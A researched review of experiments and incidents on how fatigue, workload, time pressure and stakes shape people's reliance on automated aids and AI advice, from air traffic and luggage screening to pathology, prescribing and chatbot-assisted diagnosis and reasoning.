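Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. In a logistic model, when a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.75. For a fatigue rating one point above average, the odds were lower by a factor of 1.40. If a student normally resolved 80% of such conflicts, one more point of workload would reduce that to about 70%, and one more point of fatigue would reduce it to about 74%.

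The experiment compared each student's better and worse moments, without making anyone tired or busy on purpose. This rules out the explanation that people who complain of tiredness are simply worse at the task. But workload and fatigue tended to rise together, and Griffiths and colleagues analysed them in separate models, so the two figures may partly reflect the same effect. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and participants who were not very tired responded faster when their fatigue rose.

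Students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point by which their trust in the automation exceeded their own average, the opposite of what we would expect if trust simply made people stop looking. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have trusted the automation more as they learned to predict what it would do.

The results from Berlin and the air traffic simulation can both be right, because the automation failed in different ways. In the life-support simulation, an alarm signaled every fault, and the students only had to decide whether to check the diagnosis before acting. In the air traffic simulation, no alarm signaled the conflicts that the automation missed, so students had to find them while doing other tasks. Tired people may check carefully when a signal prompts them to make a decision, yet still overlook a problem that has no signal. The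 routine air traffic tasks fit this explanation. Aircraft flashed when they needed accepting or handing off, and the students dealt with nearly all of them.

The students in Berlin also had a minor task they could neglect, since responding more slowly to the radio link let them check the diagnoses more thoroughly. An air traffic student who felt overloaded may have had no such task, and the conflicts that the automation was supposed to handle were the easiest thing to neglect.

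Another difference is that Griffiths and colleagues recorded whether students resolved a conflict, but not where they looked. A tired student may have looked at the right two aircraft and misjudged their paths. Tired people can also miss conflicts without automation. In the experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, students without an aid took an average of 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second to notice that two aircraft were at the same altitude. The air traffic figures therefore show that automation failures are more dangerous when people are tired or overloaded, but they don't show that tired people rely on automation more.

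If this explanation is right, tired users of an AI assistant may check an answer before acting on it but fail to notice what a summary has left out. An experiment could test this by giving the same sleep-deprived people both wrong answers and incomplete summaries, with the same competing tasks in each case.

### The crash of Flight 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali in Colombia when the controller offered the crew a different runway. They could land straight ahead instead of flying past the airport and turning back. The crew accepted, which left them less time to descend and set up the approach. To steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo, one of the pilots entered the letter R in the flight computer. He selected the first beacon on the computer's list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá. The airline's procedures required the other pilot to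 verify the selection, but he did not. The plane turned left towards the mountains, and the crew noticed too late. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

Colombia's civil aviation authority reported on its investigation of the accident in *Controlled Flight into Terrain* (1996). Among the probable causes, it listed the crew's inadequate use of automation and their failure to return to basic radio navigation when computer navigation became confusing and demanded an excessive workload. It named their efforts to hurry the landing as a contributing factor. The computer had carried out the pilot's entry correctly, so the crew's mistake was failing to check their own instruction rather than believing wrong advice. The crew were both short of time and overloaded, and an investigation of one crash cannot separate the two effects.

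## Short time limits: experiments with automated advice

Experimenters can separate time pressure from workload by giving people a single task and shortening the time they have for each decision. A shorter limit may make people follow an automated aid more, which helps if the aid is more accurate than a hurried person and does harm if it is not.

### Good aids and poor aids

The best-known benefit of time pressure comes from an experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid, and together they performed as well as the aid alone or better.

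A simple calculation shows how this can happen. When a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time when unhurried, and their errors are independent. The aid is then right in about 83% of disagreements, so overruling it is usually a mistake even when the person has enough time. If hurrying lowers the person's accuracy to 65%, that figure rises to about 91%. But an aid that is right only 60% of the time would be right in only about 45% of its disagreements with the hurried person, who should therefore still prefer their own answer.

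In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task, and varied both the time limit and the reliability of an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable. Time pressure made joint performance worse when reliability was low. Hurried searching would have caused some of that decline by itself, but the result suggests that time pressure made people comply more even with an unreliable aid.

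People can also keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), a follow-up to Rice and Keller's work, tested 72 students over two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who started under time pressure kept complying in the second session, even when they had time to overrule the aid. This helped them because the aid was so accurate, but the same habit would lead people to keep following a poor aid's errors when they were no longer rushed.

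*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports an experiment that varied how hard the targets were to find. Following the aid's advice under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. This is to be expected, since someone who can spot a target at a glance loses little accuracy by hurrying and has less to gain from the aid.

Time pressure may also make people ask for help more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people match missiles to missions and tightened the schedule towards the end. Under the tighter schedule, they used the automation more but did not significantly change their approach to the problem. This shows that they delegated more, but not whether they checked the automation's output.

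### Luggage X-rays

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that people with less time depended more on an automated aid. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, some with five seconds per image and others with ten. For half of the session, an aid that was right 85% of the time showed a red signal for a threat or a green one for no threat before each image. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the program record how much of each image they searched.

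Participants were right on 90.4% of images with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and the aid did not clearly reduce this drop. They were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Most of the drop in accuracy at the shorter time limit came from missed weapons. Running out of time counted as answering "no threat", which may explain some of those misses.

The aid's green signal was more reliable than its red one. In each block of 60 images, 30 contained a weapon. The aid missed one of those and raised eight false alarms, so green was right 22 times out of 23 and red 29 times out of 37. When a bag was safe, participants stopped searching sooner with the aid than without it, which was fairly sensible given how rarely green was wrong. A shorter time limit did not clearly strengthen this effect.

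### Advice before or after a first answer

Two later luggage experiments gave each participant both 4.5-second and 9-second limits. Some participants had a highly reliable aid, some had a less reliable one and some had none. In the first experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure hurt performance with or without an aid. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision, and time pressure hurt only those without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

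Advice given after a hurried first look may help people correct their mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recorded people's answers before and after advice, so they could measure any correction directly. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, then answered again with no time limit and without seeing the photographs again. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this.

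With two seconds to look, accuracy rose from about 63% on the first answer to 78% on the final one. With ten seconds, it rose from about 68% to 80%. The system's help therefore closed most of the accuracy gap between the two time limits. People switched their answer between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten.

Hurried people may have switched more often without being more willing to defer. Their first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often. Wrong first answers were about 15% more common at two seconds than at ten, while switching was 20% more common. More disagreement could therefore account for most of the extra switching, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge.

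The experiment does not establish whether hurried people accept more errors. On trials where the system was wrong, final accuracy was 44% lower than initial accuracy at two seconds, 45% lower at five and 31% lower at ten. These differences were not statistically clear, since each person saw only two wrong verdicts under each limit. Across all limits, people switched to a wrong verdict on 33% of the trials where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 6.7% of those where they had felt definite. But their confidence was similar under all three limits, so they do not seem to have adjusted it much for how little they had seen.

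A simulated medical task provides more direct evidence about checking. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters. Hua and colleagues report that time pressure hurt unaided performance and that a highly reliable aid reduced the harm. People with the aid also searched less of the image when hurried, as one would expect if they were using the advice in place of their own search.

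*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders of advice in a single experiment. Online participants acted as doctors to sick aliens. For each alien, they had to work out the best medicine from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules.

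The 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. Some always saw the AI's recommendation before answering, some always saw it after giving an initial answer, some had no AI, and some got a random mix. Half of the conditions had on-screen timers, including one that suggested spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien and turned red if participants went over. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance when it matched an AI recommendation that was wrong or was for the inferior medicine. In the table, choosing an inferior medicine counts as half a point for accuracy.

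| Condition | Seconds per alien, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 and 44 | 66% and 51% | not applicable |
| Recommendation first | 76 and 41 | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 and 55 | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was statistically clear, but accuracy barely fell and stayed above the 70% that the AI would have scored alone. At these average speeds, a participant who saw the recommendation first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with timers, compared with 16 without. Mistakes and correct treatments would both roughly double. As in the customs broker's case, whether the faster pace is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong medicine does and how much harm comes from leaving a patient waiting.

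Swaroop and colleagues also looked separately at the participants who overrelied most within the mixed group under time pressure. On hard puzzles, these participants were right about 55% of the time when the recommendation came first and 70% when they answered first. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used an answer-first procedure and varied how long people could look before their first answer and how long they could reconsider after seeing the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to look did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

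A deadline may favour whichever answer a person already has. People who answer before seeing the AI's advice need time to change their minds, and people who see the advice first need time to find a reason to reject it. That would explain why cutting the time to reconsider reduces reliance, and why timers raised overreliance most when the recommendation came first. It does not explain the luggage experiment with advice first, where hurried people did no better, although they should have if they had simply accepted the highly reliable aid's advice.

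### Pilots given wrong advice

Following advice can have far worse consequences in the air. Sarter and Schroeder had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, with ice forming on the wings or tail in 16 of them. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The aids were right 70% of the time.

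*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled the plane 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If these rates apply to all the approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls on about 39% of them, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid.

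Sarter and Schroeder report in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* that wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command. A status display shows only where the ice is supposed to be, so the pilot still has to choose a response and may notice while doing so that the plane is not behaving as expected. Bragg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious.

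Despite the paper's title, the experimenters did not vary how much time the pilots had. Icing is urgent by nature, so the stall rates show how harmful wrong advice can be in an urgent task, but not that urgency made the pilots follow it.

### Time limits and stakes

A pilot in icing conditions faces both time pressure and high stakes. Haduong and Smith (2024) studied high stakes without time pressure in *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by putting money at risk. Their 85 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the verdict of a classifier that was wrong on about half of the reviews.

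Forty participants expected a fixed payment. The other 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake. Each mistake cost $0.80 out of $2 on half of the reviews and $0.10 out of $1 on the other half. When a mistake cost $0.80, the bonus group switched from a wrong answer to correct advice more often than the fixed-payment group, and resisted wrong advice about as well. When a mistake cost $0.10, the bonus group resisted wrong advice less well than the fixed-payment group.

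The results only weakly support the title. The effects were tiny, with correlations of about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Participants with money at risk handled the advice a little differently from those with fixed payment, but their decisions were about as accurate. They were right 49% of the time, compared with 48% for fixed payment, and both rates are close to chance.

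Haduong and Smith then ran a new experiment, reported in a later version of the paper, that tested money and time separately, with a financial penalty for mistakes on some reviews and a 30-second limit on others. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but its effects on how well they used the advice were small and mixed. The time limit was more consistently harmful, lowering accuracy and making people worse at both adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. One participant wrote of the timed reviews: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

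Participants usually had time to spare, so the limit seems to have affected them partly by making them worry. A visible countdown may therefore change how people use advice even when they have enough time to check it.

Haduong and Smith attribute the harm to heavier reliance on the AI, but heavier reliance alone would have made people adopt correct advice more often, and they adopted it less. Their results look more like what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, in which people follow the advice in the wrong cases. Tatasciore and Loft found a similar problem in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where people choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. People judged less accurately which advice to accept when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent display helped but did not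 cancel the effect of the shorter limit.

By contrast, people spent extra minutes thinking when money was at risk, as they did when the stakes were higher in Johnson's experiment. The extra thought did not make them more accurate in either case. The reviews were so hard to judge that people may not have been able to do better by trying harder.

### Explaining the conflict

People under time pressure depended more on the aid in Rice and Keller's experiments, but Rieger and colleagues' screeners did not. Rieger and colleagues suggest three reasons: the earlier time limits were much stricter, the luggage aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was easy enough that people did better alone. Of these factors, their experiment varied only the time limit, and only between five and ten seconds.

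Of the possible explanations, the aid's reliability has been tested most directly, because Rice and colleagues varied it together with time pressure. Reliability affects whether extra compliance with the aid helps or hurts. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the two later luggage experiments included a highly reliable aid and still found no benefit from hurrying.

The 2013 experiment with easy and hard targets also tested difficulty directly. Hua and colleagues offer weaker support, because their evidence on difficulty comes from comparing two experiments. In the first, people scored unexpectedly well on the faces without help, and the results had the same pattern but were not statistically clear. The second used harder faces and produced a clear effect.

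None of the luggage screeners had less than 4.5 seconds, so it is still conjecture that stricter limits would have made them more dependent. In the face-matching task, the system's help did improve accuracy more at two seconds than at ten. The improvement at five seconds fell in between and was not clearly different from either.

Experiments have partly tested whether the order of advice matters. The luggage results changed when the advice came after the inspection instead of before it, but the two orders were tested in separate experiments with different participants. Swaroop and colleagues ran a better test by randomly assigning people to an order and a time condition within one experiment. Under time pressure, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the recommendation came first and by 8 when people answered first. Only the 18-point rise was clear, but that does not establish that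 the two rises differ.

Studies that test the same people with and without a deadline may also underestimate its effect if that effect carries over from one condition to the other. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When the recommendation came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a clear difference. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, much like the students who kept complying in the 2010 experiment. Carryover cannot explain the 2021 luggage result, though, because Rieger and colleagues used separate groups.

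## Clinicians using decision support under pressure

Most participants in the luggage, face-matching and alien-medicine experiments were doing tasks they had only just learned. Doctors know their work and are accountable for the results, so they may be better at recognising bad advice, even in a hurry.

### Where haste enters

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), older systems follow fixed rules and have had their greatest effect on safe prescribing. Newer ones learn from examples, and many interpret images such as photographs of skin lesions or scans of the eye. Some doctors now also ask chatbots for a diagnosis.

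To use decision support well, a clinician has to examine the patient's data, read the computer's advice and resolve any conflict between the two. A doctor in a hurry might read the computer's interpretation of a heart tracing and barely glance at the tracing, or notice a conflict but have no time to resolve it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

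Challen and colleagues state that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift. They base this on earlier work on automation and did not test it on clinicians. The flight simulations support the claim about reliable systems and competing tasks, but the sleep-deprived students in Berlin checked more than the rested ones.

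### Estimating tumour cells against a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit on pathologists doing a routine part of their job, estimating what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists judge by eye.

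The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images alone, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate shown. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half the images and substantially overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the rest. Participants could also see which cells it had detected.

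| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate overall. The countdown also seemed to do less harm when people had the AI's help, as in the face-matching experiment, but the difference was not statistically clear.

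Averages don't show how often participants ended up on the right side of the 25% threshold. Participants moved to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 judgements. They corrected an error in 29 of these and made a new one in the other 38, which are the negative consultations. Switching to the AI's answer therefore did no net good in deciding whether a sample contained enough tumour, even though the estimates were closer to the truth on average.

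Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at about 7%. This is weak evidence that time pressure does not affect how often they occur. A rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent gives the difference a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is large compared with 7%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect a change.

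Errors were larger under the countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But they had only 19 cases in each condition, the errors varied widely from case to case, and they did not test the difference statistically. By a similar rough calculation, the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be chance.

The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 is better supported (p = 0.017), but it is small. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, reliance of 0.48 gives a final answer of 29.6%, and reliance of 0.54 gives 30.8%. Extra reliance could explain the larger errors, as Rosbach and colleagues suggest, only if it rose much more than average in the cases that went wrong. An increase of 0.06 could add 8.4 points only if the two estimates were 140 points apart, and the scale stops at 100.

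The two-week gap, meant to let people forget their first answers, complicates all of these measures because someone who judges the same image twice will often give two different numbers even without advice. Some of the 38 negative consultations may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, and the reliance measure would count some of that inconsistency as reliance because it ignores the direction of a change. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much answers vary on their own.

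A separate analysis did account for direction by calculating how strongly each person's earlier estimate and the AI's estimate predicted the final answer. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the person's own estimate was 0.57 without it and 0.50 with it. Both differences are consistent with the rise in reliance. But hurried first estimates are probably noisier, which would make them predict the final answer less well even if people treated the AI the same way.

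Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. Participants reported their experience in bands of roughly five years, and each higher band was associated with 0.06 lower reliance. People with less experience than this mostly senior group might therefore rely on the AI more. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is consistent with this, although it tested experience and not time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the experiment's first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, radiologists with moderate experience rated 24.8% correctly, much closer to the inexperienced group than to the most experienced.

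Findings from a single task in which the answer is a percentage are also hard to generalise. A pathologist can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, so pressure can make errors larger without making them more common. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug must choose yes or no, so slightly more influence from the AI's advice would either change the decision or have no effect on it.

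### What the reviews found

The idea that pressure increases automation bias in medicine was well established before this experiment. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but it also introduced new errors. The review listed workload and time pressure among the conditions that might make these errors more likely, because both strain a person's mental resources.

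There was little clinical evidence on whether clinicians are more likely to drop a right answer for a wrong one when they are busy. Rosbach and colleagues point out that five of the studies in the review measured these switches, called negative consultations, but did not examine how circumstances affected the rate. Published rates ranged from 6% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled result in which wrong decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians would make the wrong decision in 30% of cases without help, that would raise the figure to about 38%. This result also doesn't show whether the effect is larger when clinicians are busy.

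Goddard and the same co-authors ran their own experiment in 2014, asking general practitioners what they would prescribe before and after seeing advice. The doctors switched from a correct to an incorrect prescription in 5.2% of cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). Lyell and colleagues report that the doctors were less accurate on difficult cases when they had no help, but that difficulty did not affect commission errors.

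In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) argue that the important factor in automation bias is how difficult the computer's advice is to verify. One look at a gauge can show that an engine has failed, whereas checking a computer's reading of a mammogram means reading the mammogram. They question the belief, held by most automation researchers, that the bias occurs only when people do several things at once. The 1993 flight simulation seemed to show this, since people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task, but in some other single-task experiments people have followed wrong computer advice.

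On this view, competing tasks are one of several things that make advice harder to check, because the doctor has to handle them on top of the check itself. A doctor with one patient and no interruptions could still rely on bad advice if checking it meant comparing a long list of symptoms, results and medicines.

The argument explains why single-task experiments disagree, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lyell and Coiera compared tasks across separate studies, which also differed in participants, aids and the errors they included. They found the literature fragmented, and few of the studies had tested statistically whether people made more errors with a faulty aid than with none. A better test would give all participants the same advice but make it harder for some of them to verify.

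### Interruptions and longer prescriptions

Lyell and colleagues attempted such a test in their prescribing experiment. Some scenarios involved prescribing three medicines and contained six relevant pieces of information, while others involved eight medicines and contained 17, so there were more possible interactions to check. In some of the three-medicine scenarios, the system also interrupted students once while they were looking at drug information. They had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before they could continue.

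| With the faulty system | Missed the harmful medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenario | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Short scenario with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Long scenario | 75.0% | 64.2% |

None of the differences from the plain short scenario was statistically clear, and most ran against the expectation that more demanding work would produce more errors.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that the interruption was easy to recover from because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to remember what they had been doing. More demanding tasks on a ward might have a different effect. The interruption also occurred only when a student opened the drug information, so it could disrupt a check but not discourage anyone from starting one. We would expect a shortage of time to discourage people from starting checks.

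The long scenarios may not have been a strong test of workload either. Without alerts, students missed the harmful medicine in 48.3% of long scenarios and 45.8% of short ones, so the extra information made it only slightly harder to find. With the faulty system, they missed it so often in short scenarios that the rate had limited room to rise in long ones. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more between the faulty system and no alerts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of workload.

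In 2018, Lyell and two co-authors published a second analysis of the experiment, this time of cognitive load, meaning how mentally demanding the students found each scenario. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a third analysis, summarises the result. The students found the long scenarios more demanding, but those who made omission errors by missing the harmful medicine had experienced lower load than those who caught it.

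Low load may have been a result of relying on the system. Checking takes effort, so a student who looked up every medicine would have found the scenario more demanding than one who waited for an alert. The finding therefore doesn't mean that giving doctors more to do would protect their patients. The air traffic students, who missed more conflicts when their workload felt higher, had competing tasks that they could not easily avoid. A questionnaire that asks how demanding a task felt does not separate the work people had to do from the effort they chose to make.

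Computer logs are better evidence of how much the students checked. In the scenarios where students opened the drug reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 26.6% with the faulty system and 18.2% with the correct one. They were less likely to look up the harmful medicine with the faulty system than with no alerts, and those who did not look it up missed the danger more often. The researchers think the reduced checking very likely caused the extra errors. But they did not assign students to check or not to check, and the students who checked more may also have known more about medicines.

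Students spent less time checking each medicine when the list was longer, but they were about as likely to open the entry for the harmful one. The share of time in the reference fell from 33.6% in short scenarios, which had three medicines, to 19.5% in long ones, which had eight. The typical short scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the typical long one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent roughly 55 seconds on drug information in the short scenarios and 63 seconds in the long ones, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. They may have picked out the medicines that looked risky and skipped the others, which would be a sensible use of limited attention.

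Among students who opened the right entry, 46% still missed the harmful medicine with the faulty system, compared with 35% when they had no alerts. Even people who check may therefore do it less well when a system's output suggests that nothing is wrong. A record of which pages a busy doctor opened would overstate how much the doctor had checked.

### Physicians given wrong chatbot advice

Medication alerts are short, and a doctor can check them against one entry in a reference book. A language model can propose a diagnosis with reasons for it, which may be harder to verify. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors responded to wrong diagnostic advice from a language model. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate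 AI answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Twenty-two doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

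Doctors with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with flawed advice made the right first choice of diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the errors did no harm in those, the loss in the other three was about twice the average loss.

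Automation bias may not explain the whole loss. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it compares wrong advice only with correct advice. Some doctors in the flawed-advice group may have missed diagnoses that they would also have missed alone but would have made with correct advice. The prescribing experiment could separate such errors from automation bias because it included scenarios without alerts.

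The trial also doesn't show whether a shortage of time made automation bias worse. Its registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time constraints in busy clinics and mental fatigue during long shifts as factors that can increase automation bias. But both groups had the same 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case on average, and the only planned difference between them was the errors. The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled even when they have several minutes to think. They might do worse with three minutes, or they might consult the chatbot less.

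Some papers make stronger claims about time pressure than these experiments justify. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, writes that reviews "confirm" that automation bias is more common under time pressure. The pathology experiment, which varied the time available, found no change in how often automation bias occurred.

### Shifts and caseloads

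Clinicians usually work through a queue of patients or scans, getting more tired as the shift goes on, and seldom face a ten-second countdown. To find out how queues and fatigue affect reliance on AI, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians through busy and quiet periods. Neither the pathology experiment nor the physician trial did this, and even the long prescribing scenarios lasted only a few minutes each.

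Workload is difficult to isolate in hospital records even when no AI is involved. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, analysed 8,338 emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote over 37 shifts at a hospital in Shanghai. Senior radiologists reviewed every report, and the researchers counted only corrections that could have affected a patient's treatment or led to controversy.

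| Part of shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Seniors corrected a smaller share of reports later in each shift, the opposite of what we would expect if tiredness were the main cause of errors. But the radiologists had fewer scans to read by then, especially after 2 a.m., so a lighter workload may have made up for the tiredness. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because the first part of the day shift and the first part of the night shift were equally busy but had different correction rates. Rest may be one reason for that difference, since radiologists had at least 24 hours off before a night shift but no special rest before a day shift.

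The correction rate also depends on the seniors, who worked through the same hours. If they were tired at 5 a.m. and overlooked more mistakes, the rate would fall even if the juniors made as many errors as before.

An AI system would add a further difficulty because its accuracy can vary with the cases that come in at different hours. If night scans included more injuries and the AI was worse at reading injuries, radiologists would accept more wrong advice at night even if they were just as careful. Researchers could allow for this by recording the AI's advice for every scan, having rested experts who had not seen that advice determine the correct reading later, and comparing only similar scans. They would also need radiologists to record their own reading before seeing the AI's, and few hospitals would ask for that extra step during a busy shift.

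## People using language models against the clock

A deadline can change people's behaviour at several points when they use a language model, because they choose whether to ask, what to ask and how much of a long reply to keep, whereas a decision aid gives one verdict on each case. In three experiments published in 2026, researchers varied how much time people had while working with a chatbot or coding assistant. They measured how often people followed wrong answers to puzzles, how well they argued a case from documents, and how much of a programming job they handed over.

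### Reasoning puzzles with a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. They expected time pressure to increase surrender because people in a hurry are less likely to notice that an answer conflicts with something they know.

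To test this, they used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. For each puzzle, participants could consult or ignore a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

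The first experiment had 359 participants and no deadline. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

Many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the drop in accuracy is a better guide to the chatbot's influence. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, including those where people didn't open it. If it affected only the people who opened it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although it was wrong about half the time.

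In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on six puzzles and worked alone on one, which came at a random point in the sequence. Of these, 257 had unlimited time and 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
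| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
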